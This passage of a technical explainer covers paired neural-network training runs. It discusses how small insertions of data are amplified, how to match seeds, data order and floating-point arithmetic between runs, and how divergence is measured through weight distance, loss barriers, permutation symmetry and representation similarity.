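# Growth of small differences during neural network training and what it means for paired runs

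## Paired training runs and the question they are meant to answer

Paired training runs are two runs of the same neural network training procedure that share their starting weights, data order and settings, and differ in one deliberate change. Usually, an experimenter inserts a few documents into the training data of one run and leaves them out of the other, called its *twin*. Comparing the two finished models is meant to show what effect the documents had. The comparison is hard to interpret because training can amplify even a very small change, so the models may end up different in ways that have little to do with the content of the inserted text.

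### What happens in a training run

A neural network consists of a large set of adjustable numbers, its *weights*, and a fixed procedure for computing an output from an input and those weights. A language model takes text as input and gives a probability for each possible next *token* (a word or a piece of a word). Training starts from an *initialization*, a set of weights drawn by a random number generator. The training program then repeats one operation thousands of times. It takes a *batch* of text, has the network predict every token in it, and computes the *loss*, the average negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to each correct token. With natural logarithms, the unit of loss is the *nat*. If a model's loss on a sentence falls by 0.1 nats per token, the probability it gives to each correct token has risen by a factor of about 1.1 on (geometric) average.

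Next the program works out the *gradient*, a list with one entry per weight that gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased. It moves every weight a short way in the opposite direction:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η(t) · g(t)

Here θ(t) stands for all the weights at step t, g(t) for the gradient on that step's batch, and η(t) for the *learning rate*, which scales the size of the update. Most language-model recipes raise the learning rate from near zero during a *warmup*, then lower it during the *decay*. For example, Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, trained a set of small language models with 124 million weights each. Each batch held 256 rows of 1,024 tokens, and a run took 9,536 steps, or about 2.5 billion tokens. The learning rate climbed to 0.0006 over the first 200 steps and then followed a cosine curve down to a tenth of that.

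In practice, the program usually passes the gradient to an *optimizer* such as AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and uses them to scale each weight's move. The full state of a run at any moment is therefore the weights plus those averages. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the weights saved during or at the end of training. Restarting training from a checkpoint and repeating what happened next also requires the optimizer state, as Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rewriting History*, a recipe for altering a stretch of training data and retraining over it.

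### A run as a function, and a pair as two values of it

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, write a whole run as the repeated application of one training map to the initial weights. Their map has a second argument for everything random: which examples land in which batch, any random alteration of the examples, and small irregularities in the hardware's arithmetic. For questions about data, it helps to take the data sequence out of that second argument and give it a place of its own:

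θ(T) = F(θ(0), D, ξ)

D is the ordered sequence of batches, ξ is the remaining randomness, and T is the last step. A *seed* is the number that fixes a run's random choices, chiefly the initial weights and the data order. If the hardware also behaves identically, F returns the same weights each time we repeat the run.

A paired run is then a second value of the same function, F(θ(0), D′, ξ), where D′ is D with the inserted documents in it and the other inputs are unchanged. The starting weights need not be random. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, started from a released checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and used the institute's published continuation of that checkpoint as the twin.

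Writing the run this way also shows where the inserted text enters the arithmetic. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, write each step's gradient as a weighted sum over the examples in the batch, so that leaving a document out amounts to setting its weight in the sum to zero. A document that occurs once therefore alters the sum at one step only. Every later batch is the same in both runs. The later gradients nonetheless differ, because the program computes each gradient at the current weights, and the current weights are no longer the same. A formula that Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) derive in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* implies that, under plain gradient descent, a small difference Δ between the two sets of weights passes from one step to the next approximately as

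Δ(t+1) ≈ (I − η(t) · H(t)) · Δ(t)

where I is the identity matrix and H(t) is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on the shared batch, a description of how the loss curves. Along some directions in weight space this multiplication shrinks the difference, and along others it enlarges it. The inserted document appears nowhere in the formula. Once its step has passed, the fate of the difference depends on the rest of the data and on the learning rate.

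### What the twin is for

A paired run is meant to show what a model would have been like without particular documents, which is hard to judge from a single finished model. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, give the example of a sentence that a model has memorized. With ordinary pretrained models, it is hard to tell whether the model memorized the sentence because it was simple or because it occurred many times in the corpus. They therefore trained models of one billion and eight billion weights in two versions, one standard and one perturbed. The perturbed version went through the same training, except that its corpus also contained book passages, biographies and test questions. They chose at random how many times to insert each text, from zero to 256, so that repetition was no longer correlated with simplicity.

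Interpretability researchers, who try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, want the answer so that they can test their methods. To test a method for finding what has changed inside a model, they need cases where the change is already known. They usually create such cases by deliberately training a quirk into a model, and they call the result a *model organism*. Some of the methods under test are forms of *model diffing*, which compares the internal activations of two closely related models.

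In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 model organisms with quirks such as false beliefs about baking cakes or a habit of bringing up submarines. How well interpretability methods recovered a quirk depended strongly on how the researchers had trained it in, even among models that showed it about equally often. One of their seven training methods resembles a paired run, because it repeats a stage of the model's original training with part of the data altered to carry the quirk. The resulting models were often harder to interpret than those made the usual way, with a short burst of extra training on the quirk alone. A paired run thus gives interpretability researchers a deliberately planted difference that arose in conditions closer to ordinary training.

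Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of chosen documents from a finished model. The natural standard for success is a model that never trained on those documents.

### Three components of a difference

In an invented example, a team inserts five encyclopedia articles about a fictional lighthouse at Varn Point into one training run and keeps a twin without them. After training, the twin's loss on a sentence giving the year the lighthouse was built is 3.10 nats per token, and the other model's is 3.04. The comparison with the twin is not enough by itself to attribute the 0.06-nat difference to the articles.

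The team also tests both models on an article about a different lighthouse, which neither run contained. The model with the insertion again does better than the twin, by 0.04 nats. The team then trains a third model with five pages of a tax manual in the places where the lighthouse articles had gone (a *placebo insertion*). This model's loss on the Varn Point sentence is 3.07, 0.03 below the twin's, although the tax manual never mentions a lighthouse.

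The original 0.06 may therefore contain any of the following:

- A **content effect**, which depends on what these particular documents said. It would show up as a lower loss on the correct year and not on a wrong one.
- A **general shift** towards text of a similar kind. Five articles about other lighthouses would have produced it too, because it comes from shared subject matter, vocabulary and format.
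- An **amplified disturbance**, which any text would have caused. The insertion nudged the weights at some step, and the training that followed enlarged the nudge.

The team cannot find the content effect by subtracting 0.04 from 0.06, because the disturbance may not have moved both lighthouse texts by the same amount.

These problems occur in practice. Banaei and colleagues inserted thousands of documents, with most of the text coming from scientific papers on arXiv. One exposure to a paper raised its log-likelihood by 0.0232 nats per token more than that of a similar paper they had left out. But the left-out papers also gained 0.0421 nats relative to the twin run, a larger change even though neither run had included them. This is *spillover*, a change in predictions on documents that nobody inserted. Hardware irregularities may account for a little of it but are unlikely to account for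 most, since two runs of the same recipe with different seeds differed by only 0.0001 nats on average on text that nobody had inserted. Removing documents creates a similar difficulty. Nadkarni and colleagues warn that removing a large set also changes token frequencies and the mix of subjects, while an edit of a few tokens may be too small to have any effect.

Evidence that training amplifies small disturbances comes from experiments that leave the text unchanged. Kwok and colleagues altered as little as one weight early in training, kept everything else identical, and found that the two copies reliably diverged. Changing the text can have much the same effect. In Speck and Shepard's experiments, a passage of random characters left models about as far from their twins, in weights, as fluent prose did.

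In a perfectly matched pair, the insertion causes all three components of the gap. The twin is the model that would have existed without the documents, so someone who only wants to know whether the documents made any difference to this model can use the whole gap. The whole gap is less suitable for measuring the effect of what the documents *said*. An interpretability researcher who looks for a trace of the Varn Point lighthouse inside the model will want the content effect and will treat the rest as interference. The distinction between content effect and general shift also depends on the question. If someone asks what a collection of lighthouse articles does for a model, a better command of lighthouse articles is a valid answer.

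### One run or the average over many

How much the disturbance matters depends on which of two quantities one is after. Let m be some measurement of a finished model, such as its loss on the Varn Point sentence. The *single-run effect* is the difference for one particular seed:

d = m(F(θ(0), D′, ξ)) − m(F(θ(0), D, ξ))

The *average effect* is the mean of d over many seeds. It describes the effect the documents tend to have under this training procedure, which may differ from their effect in any one run.

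Ilyas and Engstrom argue for studying the single-run effect because people often want to know what a training example did to the specific model in front of them. They add that once initialization and data order are fixed, the outcome varies only with the data and becomes predictable in principle. When a small image classifier was retrained without a random 1% of its data, their method's predicted losses had a correlation of 0.96 with the actual ones, against 0.25 for earlier methods. This result depends on *smoothness*, which means that doubling a small change in an example's weight should roughly double the change in the output. Ilyas and Engstrom concede that many standard training routines lack this property and need modification first. Without smoothness, one can still measure the single-run effect by training both models and subtracting, but the result is a poor guide to any other case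 because a slightly different insertion might have given a very different number.

The argument for averaging is older. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, observed that most findings about BERT, a widely used language model, rested on a single checkpoint. Such findings hold for that artifact, and may or may not hold for the procedure that produced it. They trained 25 versions from different seeds and recommended that anyone testing an intervention apply it at each seed, take the difference from the untreated model with the same seed, and average the differences. The gain from pairing depends on how alike the two models remain. If A and B are the measurements on the treated and untreated models, then

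Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 · Cov(A, B)

so whatever the two share through their common seed cancels. If training amplifies the insertion until a model resembles its twin no more than it resembles a run from another seed, the covariance is close to zero and pairing saves nothing.

Averaging over seeds also weakens the disturbance, to the extent that the disturbance raises a given prediction at one seed and lowers it at another, but a content effect or a general shift should mostly keep its sign. Averaging will not remove a drift shared by all injected runs, and Speck and Shepard found such a drift, with the same sign at all eight of their seeds.

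A single pair is a risky estimate of the average. Ilyas and Engstrom split the expected squared error of any prediction f̂ of a model's output f into two parts:

E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + Var(f)

A better method can shrink the first part, but no choice of method affects the second, which is the variation between seeds. Even the true effect of a training example, found by actual retraining, varies with initialization and batch composition, according to *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023). In *f-INE* (2025), the scores from three common estimation methods were inconsistent when only the shuffling of the data changed.

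The average effect can also be misleading, because it can be near zero even when the effect in every run is large. In a toy regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing one training point shifted the mean prediction only modestly but greatly increased the spread of predictions between runs.

Paired runs have different targets in interpretability and unlearning. An interpretability researcher wants to explain the difference between two particular models, which is a single-run question. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues) defines the goal of unlearning in terms of the whole distribution of models that retraining without the documents would give, because each new seed leads to slightly different weights.

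## Making two runs identical except for the inserted data

A paired run should change the data sequence D and keep the starting weights θ(0) and the remaining randomness ξ the same. To do this, an experimenter has to match the starting weights, the order and grouping of the data, the streams of random numbers, the training settings and the optimizer state, and make the hardware do its arithmetic the same way in both runs. Using the same seed matches some of these but doesn't affect the arithmetic.

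### What has to match

The starting weights are the easiest item to check. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) repeated training runs from DataDecide, a public collection of language models trained on different corpora. The right seed exactly reproduced all 99 arrays of the released starting weights. With other seeds, only the normalization weights matched, because they always start at one. A run that starts from a checkpoint must start from the right one. Banaei and colleagues found that the default download of OLMo 2 1B was neither the checkpoint they needed to start from nor the endpoint of any of the Allen Institute's three seeded continuations.

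The data order must also match. OLMo's data loader cuts the corpus into chunks of 4,096 tokens, shuffles the chunk numbers once with a seeded random number generator, and reads 512 chunks per step in that order. The shuffle depends on the number of chunks, so adding even one chunk changes the order under the same seed. Banaei and colleagues had files with about 12.2 million chunks, while the official set had 12.6 million, so they computed both shuffles and placed each chunk where the loader would read it at the right step.

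Two runs can also group documents differently even if they use the same documents in the same order. Most language-model training uses *packing*, which fills fixed-length rows with one document after another, so where each row begins depends on the length of everything before it. The grouping determines which documents share a weight update and which earlier text the model can use to predict each token.

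Some recipes draw random numbers throughout training. *Dropout* switches off a random part of the network at each step, and *data augmentation* alters the examples at random, for instance by cropping images. If one run makes an extra draw from a shared stream of random numbers, every later draw from it shifts. Banaei et al. and Chang et al. avoided the problem by training without dropout.

The learning-rate schedule usually depends on the planned length of the run, so inserting extra text can change the learning rate at every step. Two runs with the same settings file can also differ if their code does. In Banaei and colleagues' run, the file set the strength of one penalty term in the loss to 0.00001, but the training code ignored that entry and used its default of 0.0001. The twin's checkpoints do not record which version of the code produced them.

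Finally, the two runs must have the same optimizer state, position in the data and random number generator state, both at the start and after any interruption. Banaei and colleagues restarted their run four times, each time restoring its position in the data and the state of its random number generators.

### Why the same sum can come out differently

Computers do the arithmetic of training in *floating point*, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after each addition. The order of the additions can therefore change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. From left to right, it gets 100.4, rounds to 100, adds the second 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. In general the machine returns

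fl(a + b) = (a + b)(1 + δ)

where fl(a + b) is the stored result and δ is a small rounding error that depends on a and b.

A gradient is a sum over every token in the batch, and a GPU (the type of chip most training runs on) computes it in pieces. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways the order of addition can change. One is a change in layout, since the program may combine four partial sums with four GPUs and eight with eight GPUs. Another is the choice of *kernel*, the small program that carries out one operation on the chip. Training software often times several kernels and picks the fastest, and different kernels add in different orders.

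An experimenter can hold both of these constant by fixing the machines and the software. *Atomic additions* are harder to control. They let each part of the chip add its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes, so the order of the additions depends on which parts finish first. They are common in the backward pass of attention, the part of the gradient computation that runs through the layers where a language model combines information from different positions in the text.

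GPUs seem to compute consistently. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) tested finished models on various NVIDIA GPUs and found that their outputs repeated exactly unless the software used atomic functions. Those tests did not cover training, but Rhyner and colleagues repeated a training run on two GPUs and got the same result bit for bit. When they used four GPUs instead, some of the model's predicted tokens changed before any training. The change affected 18 times as many tokens in a 4-bit number format as in a 16-bit one.

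Repeated runs of ordinary pretraining software give different results even on a fixed layout. Chang and colleagues trained three copies of a one-billion-weight model from the same starting weights, with the same seed, code and settings. After the first step, at least 93 of the 99 weight arrays differed between any two copies. The difference was only about 2.5 millionths of the overall size of the weights, but it grew as training went on. Chang and colleagues suspect the attention kernel, but they did not isolate the cause. Two of the copies ran on one machine and the third on another machine with the same type of GPU. After 100 steps, the distance between copies on different machines was only 7% larger than the distance between the two on the same machine.

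Chang and colleagues cite several earlier studies of image classifiers and small language models in which runs diverged even though every seed was fixed. One of these is *Randomness in Neural Network Training* (Zhuang et al., 2022).

### What deterministic training costs

Training is *deterministic* if repeating it gives exactly the same weights. How much this slows training depends on what counts as repeating it, and the guarantee with the least overhead covers only the same software on the same hardware in the same layout. It requires kernels that add in a fixed order, which can be slower because some parts of the chip have to wait for others. According to *DASH* (2026), deterministic mode can reduce the throughput of a widely used attention kernel by up to 37.9%. Better scheduling recovers some of the loss, making the deterministic backward pass up to 1.28 times as fast. Attention is only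 part of a training step, so the slowdown for a whole run can be much smaller. Rhyner and colleagues list a reported overhead of 2% for Megatron Core, a library for training large models.

PyTorch, the most common framework for training neural networks, has a mode that uses deterministic operations and stops with an error where none exists. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) points out that the mode's guarantee covers only one release on one platform. A software update between paired runs can therefore undo it. The same paper describes the training software of DeepSeek-V4, a large Chinese language model, as deterministic from end to end. This shows that determinism is possible at the scale of leading models, although most published runs are not deterministic.

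Getting the same bits from different kinds of hardware slows training more. Rhyner and colleagues report that OPEN-1B, a system for replaying a training run on another type of chip, takes 5.2 to 6.8 times as long as ordinary training. Their own method is faster. Rounding happens only when a sum needs more digits than the format can hold, so if every partial sum fits, the additions are exact and their order doesn't matter. When they trained on web text with 4-bit numbers, 99.2% of matrix multiplication outputs needed no more than the 24 bits that the hardware's usual running total provides. Their program checks for this condition where it is likely to hold and uses slower exact arithmetic elsewhere. Training an eight-billion-weight model for 200 steps gave identical results on AMD and NVIDIA chips. At the larger input sizes they tested, each step took 11.8% to 60.5% longer than in the same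 4-bit training without exact sums.

A team that trains both runs of a pair needs only the guarantee that is easiest to provide, as long as it keeps the machines, layout and software the same. A team that uses someone else's released model as the twin may be unable to match it exactly. If the original run used atomic additions, nobody recorded the order in which they happened, and no later method can reproduce that order.

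### Replacing, adding and deleting text

Even with perfect arithmetic, the way an experimenter inserts a document can make two runs differ by much more than that document. Suppose a run trains on twelve documents, A to L, in batches of four, and the experimenter wants to insert a document X.

| Step | Twin | X replaces C | X added after B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A B C D | A B X D | A B X C |
| 2 | E F G H | E F G H | D E F G |
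| 3 | I J K L | I J K L | H I J K |

Replacing C with X leaves steps 2 and 3 unchanged. Adding X pushes one document from each batch into the next, so each later gradient is a sum over a different set of documents. Document L drops out unless the run gets another step. In a run of thousands of steps, the comparison with the twin would measure the effect of X together with that of thousands of slightly regrouped batches. Deleting a document shifts the later documents in the other direction. With packed text, the shift need not be a whole document. If someone added 194 tokens to a stream cut into rows of 1,024, every later row would begin 194 tokens earlier in the original text.

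Replacement is therefore the better choice for paired runs, and both Banaei and colleagues and Speck and Shepard used it. Its drawback is that only the twin trains on the displaced text, so the difference between the two models reflects the loss of that text as well as the addition of the new one. Some of the documents Banaei and colleagues inserted were edited Wikipedia pages, and they found after training that a few of the displaced chunks contained the original versions. They found 49 test documents that overlapped substantially with displaced text, and the effect had no consistent direction.

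Speck and Shepard's design removes much of this problem. They replaced one row of 1,024 tokens with a fixed surrounding text that contained a 194-token passage. The training data for a model with the insertion differs from its twin's across the whole row, but the data for two models with different passages differs only in those 194 tokens, because the same row was replaced and the surrounding text was the same. For questions about a passage, they therefore compared two models with insertions instead of either one with the twin.

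Some experiments test the effect of deleting data. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for sentences that help a language model learn grammatical rules those sentences do not directly illustrate. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they removed the 60,000 sentences that an estimation method had rated most influential, about 2.5% of the corpus, and retrained with the original model's initialization, data order and hyperparameters. Removing this much text disturbs a large share of the batches regardless of its content, so they also trained models without 60,000 random sentences of the same lengths and similar word frequency. For every phenomenon and in all five models they tested, accuracy was lower without the influential sentences than without the random ones, with a median difference of about 12 percentage points. Since both removals disturb training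 to a similar extent, this difference is much better evidence about the influential sentences than a comparison with the original model would be.

To remove only a few documents, an experimenter can also leave them in place and set their loss weights to zero. This keeps the batch boundaries unchanged, but the documents may still serve as context for later text in the same row.

### Checking that a pair is a pair

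Speck and Shepard used the most complete check, a *hash* of the weights just before the change. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short string, and files that differ in even one bit almost certainly give different strings. They inserted the data at step 200. At step 199, each model's hash matched its twin's, and this held across two machines. One matching hash confirms that the starting weights, the data order and the arithmetic up to that step were the same, but not that the arithmetic stays repeatable afterwards. To test that, one can train the twin a second time and compare the final hashes, or repeat a shorter stretch, which takes less compute.

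Printed training logs are a poor substitute for comparing the weights directly. In Chang and colleagues' test with three copies, the weights differed after one step, but the logged loss, printed to four digits, did not differ until somewhere between steps 7 and 26.

Banaei and colleagues could not match hashes of weights, because the twin run was trained on another organization's hardware, so they checked the data instead. They kept a *manifest*, a fixed record of which text belonged at which position. Before training, they compared all 24,081 inserted chunks with the manifest and 20,000 of the unchanged chunks with the official files. Before each launch, they repeated a smaller version of this check and verified hashes of the settings, the software image and the starting checkpoint. After training, they audited the order in which the program had read the data. The saved index matched the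 planned order, and every inserted copy was in the right place.

A document can be inserted at the correct position and still not affect training. OLMo's code ignores the loss on chunks with long runs of repeated tokens, and this filter excluded 43 of the inserted chunks. Two documents with only one copy each contributed no gradient, although the manifest correctly listed them as inserted.

If the original team did not publish its data order, the released models can help confirm a reconstruction, because a language model has a lower loss on batches it has just trained on. Chang and colleagues took early checkpoints of smaller DataDecide models and measured their loss on the 50 batches that should have come just before each checkpoint. The loss was about 0.30 nats lower under the order rebuilt for a model's own seed than under any other order.

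Banaei and colleagues trained on 16 GPUs and the Allen Institute on 256, with different attention kernels and compilation settings, so the arithmetic in the two runs may have differed. The data audit shows that both runs read the same text outside the insertions, but not that they would have ended with the same weights without the insertions. Banaei and colleagues could measure that difference by training on the official data on their own machines, which would require another full run.

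### Runs that share only part of a seed

Chang and colleagues used one-billion-weight models to test whether a partial match is better than none when a complete match is difficult. In DataDecide, one seed sets both the initial weights and the data order, so they trained two new models to separate the two factors. One combined the initial weights of a first released run with the data order of a second, and the other did the reverse. With the two released runs, they had four pretrained models. They then put each through the same safety training four times, with the examples in a different order each time, which produced 16 models.

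To compare the models, they gave each one the same 3,212 prompts, sampled 20 responses to each, and recorded the share of responses that were not refusals. For two models a and b, they then computed the correlation r between these rates across prompts. Twenty samples give only a rough estimate of each rate, which would keep even two identical models from reaching a correlation of 1. They therefore divided by a correction for sampling noise:

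corrected correlation = r / √(ρ(a) · ρ(b))

Here ρ is a model's reliability, estimated from how well the rates in two halves of its responses agreed.

Pairs that shared only the initial weights had a mean corrected correlation of 0.822, the same as pairs that shared only the data order. Pairs that shared neither had a mean of 0.823. Models from the same pretrained model that differed only in the order of the safety training reached 0.985, so the measure can detect similarity.

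Every pair that shared one factor combined a model trained on DataDecide's hardware and software with one trained on Chang and colleagues' own. The pairs that shared neither factor were not mixed in this way. If the change of hardware and software made models less alike, it could have hidden a small benefit from sharing one factor. An additional comparison using only models trained on Chang and colleagues' machines gave 0.834 for shared initial weights, 0.818 for shared data order and 0.815 for neither. This looks like a small advantage for shared initial weights, but each figure comes from only one pair of pretrained models, and the model that supplied the highest figure also correlated more strongly with everything else.

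The number of pretrained models also limits the experiment. The confidence intervals around the main differences are only about ±0.008, but they reflect only the choice of prompts. Chang and colleagues also estimated the uncertainty by leaving out one pretrained model at a time, which gave standard errors of 0.04 to 0.05. Either factor alone is therefore unlikely to account for most of the gap between 0.82 and 0.985, but the experiment could easily have missed a small contribution.

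Sharing both factors did not help much either. Chang and colleagues retrained one of the released models twice with its original seed, but without deterministic kernels. The three versions had a mean correlation of 0.844, compared with 0.814 for models with different seeds. On harmless prompts, they were less alike than models with different seeds (0.819 compared with 0.851). On this measure, runs that share a seed but not the exact arithmetic are only slightly more alike than runs with different seeds, so pairing them removes little of the variation between runs.

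Runs that refuse quite different prompts can still have almost the same average loss. After step 10,000, the held-out loss of every new run stayed within about 0.011 nats of the mean of the three released runs, whichever parts of the seed it shared, and the released runs themselves differed from that mean by up to 0.008 nats.

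## Measuring how far two runs have separated

Comparing the weights of two finished models tests whether the weights are the same. Measuring the loss of the models between them in weight space tests whether they lie in the same low-loss region, and comparing their predictions tests whether they behave alike. Models with the same weights also lie in the same region and behave alike. Otherwise, none of these properties implies another, so two runs can be far apart on one measure and close on another.

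### Distance between weights

Euclidean distance treats each model's weights as the coordinates of a point:

‖θ − θ′‖ = √( Σᵢ (θᵢ − θ′ᵢ)² )

The Euclidean distance between two runs' weights is zero only if every weight is the same. It can be computed without test data, but it doesn't show whether a difference in the weights affects the output. Shifting a million weights by 0.001 each gives a distance of 1, and so does shifting a single weight by 1.

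Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues found large distances between networks that were otherwise hard to tell apart in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020). They copied partly trained image classifiers and trained the copies on different data orders. The final distance between two copies of ResNet-20, a small classifier, could be more than half the distance the network travels during all of training, yet every network on the straight line between them reached full test accuracy.

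The distance can also depend very little on the size of the original disturbance. Kwok and colleagues perturbed a larger classifier near the start of *fine-tuning* (further training on a new task). A perturbation of about 0.001% of the size of the network's initial weights led to a final distance of 39.4, and one a thousand times larger led to 40.4. In their small classifiers, distance was strongly related to the loss barrier, the next measure in this section, but the two had little or no correlation in fine-tuned language models.

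### The loss barrier

To measure a loss barrier, one averages the weights of the two models in varying proportions and tests each mixture. With a share α of the second model, the mixture has weights (1 − α)θ + αθ′. The barrier is the largest amount by which a mixture's loss exceeds the same weighted average of the two endpoint losses:

B(θ, θ′) = max over α from 0 to 1 of [ L((1 − α)θ + αθ′) − (1 − α)L(θ) − αL(θ′) ]

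Suppose two language models each have a loss of 3.2 nats per token, and the worst mixture, halfway between them, has a loss of 3.35, so the barrier is 0.15 nats. *Perplexity*, the exponential of the loss, is 24.5 for each model and 28.5 for the mixture, an increase of about 16%. The mixture's predictions are roughly as uncertain as a choice among 28.5 equally likely tokens, compared with 24.5 for the original models.

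Two networks have *linear mode connectivity* if the barrier between them is close to zero (a "mode" here is a solution that training has found). A *basin* is a low-loss region of weight space in which networks are connected this way. The path has to be straight for the test to be informative, because earlier researchers found that separately trained networks can usually be joined by a curved path of low loss. A low barrier is limited evidence about the surrounding landscape. Kwok and colleagues note that it is a necessary condition for the region to be bowl-shaped, and that they need additional assumptions to infer from it that two networks share a basin.

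Frankle and colleagues use a slightly different formula, which subtracts the plain average of the two endpoints at every α. The two agree when the endpoints have the same loss. If one model has a loss of 3.0 and the other 3.4, and the loss climbs steadily from one to the other, the formula above gives zero and theirs gives 0.2, because the worse endpoint is 0.2 above the average. The choice of formula matters for paired runs if the inserted data has made one model generally worse.

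Researchers can't test every mixture, so they choose a grid. Kwok and colleagues used 11 evenly spaced points, Speck and Shepard used 21, and Frankle and colleagues used 30. On a given set of test examples, a coarse grid can only underestimate the barrier, because the highest loss may fall between two points. The error is small for a broad hump, but a coarse grid could miss a narrow peak. Each extra point requires running another full model over the test text. The amount of text also affects the result, though Speck and Shepard found that their 512 windows of 1,024 tokens were enough. When they recomputed eight barriers with four times as much text, none changed by more than 1.31%.

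### Which loss to use, and how close to zero

The barrier can be measured on training data or on held-out data. Kwok and colleagues used training loss because they were studying the landscape in which training takes place. Their networks had almost no loss on the training images, so it had more room to rise, and barriers on test data were slightly lower. The choice of data can change whether two networks count as connected. Copies of Inception-v3, a large image classifier, met Frankle and colleagues' criterion for connectivity on test images if they separated at least 16% of the way through training, but on training images they did not meet it at any separation point tested.

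Held-out text is usually the better choice for paired runs, because the two models were trained on slightly different data. A passage in only one model's training data would lower the loss at that model's end of the line for reasons unrelated to the loss landscape. Speck and Shepard set their test text aside before training and checked that it mentioned neither of the people named in their two prose insertions.

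Frankle and colleagues treated two networks as connected if the error rate rose by less than 2 percentage points between them. They chose this margin to allow for noise and to match the small rises that earlier researchers had found along curved paths. It does not carry over to language-model loss, for two reasons:

- An error rate is a share of examples and runs from 0 to 100%, but loss in nats has no such scale. Two percent of a loss of 3.2 is 0.064 nats, which raises perplexity by 6.6%. A rise of 0.02 nats raises it by 2%. Neither has any particular connection to 2% of images.
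- Error changes only when the network's first choice changes from right to wrong or back. If the probability of the correct class falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the classifier is still right, but its loss on that example has risen by 0.41 nats. A line between two networks can therefore have a loss barrier and no error barrier.

There is no agreed barrier below which two language models count as linearly connected. The average barrier between Speck and Shepard's models and their twins was 0.148 nats, almost the same as in the example above. They describe such pairs as nearly linearly connected, mainly because the average barrier between models from different seeds was much larger, at 4.93 nats. But a barrier of 0.148 nats raises perplexity by 16%, which is a noticeable loss of quality, and someone who required mixtures to be as good as the endpoints would not call these models connected. Reporting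 the barrier in nats, along with the barrier between seeds, is clearer than giving only a yes or no.

### Reordered neurons

Two networks can compute exactly the same function and still have a large distance and a high barrier between them. Consider a network with one input x and two neurons:

f(x) = v₁ · max(0, w₁x) + v₂ · max(0, w₂x)

Let w₁ = 1, w₂ = −1 and v₁ = v₂ = 1. The first neuron responds to positive inputs and the second to negative ones, and their sum is the absolute value of x. Swapping the neurons gives w₁ = −1 and w₂ = 1 and leaves the output unchanged. But the weights, listed as (w₁, w₂, v₁, v₂), have moved from (1, −1, 1, 1) to (−1, 1, 1, 1), a distance of √8, or about 2.83. This is more than either network's distance from zero, which is 2. Averaging the two networks' weights makes w₁ and w₂ both zero, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every input.

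This is *permutation symmetry*. In a larger network, one can reorder the neurons of any hidden layer without changing the network's output, as long as the next layer's incoming weights are reordered to match. *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) gives the number of equivalent arrangements as the product of d! over the hidden layers, where d is the number of neurons in a layer. A single layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 arrangements. One can also reorder a language model's attention heads, the parallel units within each attention layer, in the same way.

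The symmetry inflates distances between seeds much more than distances within a pair. Expanding the square of the Euclidean distance shows why:

‖θ − θ′‖² = ‖θ‖² + ‖θ′‖² − 2 θ·θ′

Networks from different random starts have no common ordering of neurons, so the fifth neuron in one need not correspond to the fifth neuron in the other. If weights in matching positions are unrelated, the dot product of the two weight vectors is close to zero, and the distance mostly reflects how large the weights are. Two such networks would be about equally far apart whether they had learned similar functions or very different ones. Two runs that start from the same network share an initial ordering, so far less of the distance between them comes from differences in neuron order.

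Speck and Shepard compared activations neuron by neuron with cosine similarity, which is 1 for activations that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. Models and their twins scored between 0.82 and 0.96. For models from different seeds, the median score was between −0.0004 and 0.0042, even though they were very similar by a measure that ignores neuron order.

Before computing a barrier, one can try to undo the reordering. *Activation matching* pairs neurons that respond alike to the same inputs, a standard assignment problem that can be solved exactly and efficiently for each layer. *Weight matching* needs no data and searches for the reordering that makes the two sets of weights overlap most. Finding the best reordering for all layers together is computationally intractable, so the usual algorithm works on one layer at a time. The barrier after alignment is therefore an upper bound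 on the barrier under the best reordering. Crisostomi describes a conjecture by other researchers that, with the right reordering, most trained networks would share one basin.

Kwok and colleagues applied weight matching to pairs of small classifiers that began identical and then diverged, but it did not lower the barriers. Because the method partly lowers barriers between networks trained from different seeds, they argue that the networks in each pair had learned different functions. Their argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because the search may have missed a better reordering. In their transformers (the type of network behind most language models), the search found only the original order.

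Even after a good alignment, a barrier may remain that has little to do with basins, because averaging two networks can change the mean and spread of the mixture's activations. Crisostomi describes a method called REPAIR that resets the mean and spread to the averages of the two endpoints, which greatly improves the mixture. Reordering neurons is only one of the changes that don't affect a network's function. In the two-neuron network, doubling w₁ and halving v₁ also leaves the output the same, and no reordering can undo it.

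### Similarity of internal representations

A comparison of activations can avoid the ordering problem by asking which inputs a model treats as similar, instead of what each neuron does. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced *centered kernel alignment* (CKA) to neural networks for this purpose. The calculation has three steps:

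1. Run both models on the same n inputs and record the activations at a chosen layer in tables X and Y, with one row per input and one column per neuron. Subtract each column's mean.
2. Compute K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. Each is an n-by-n table, and the entry for inputs i and j is large if the model's activations on the two are alike.
3. Compare the two tables:

CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / √( ⟨K, K⟩ · ⟨L, L⟩ )

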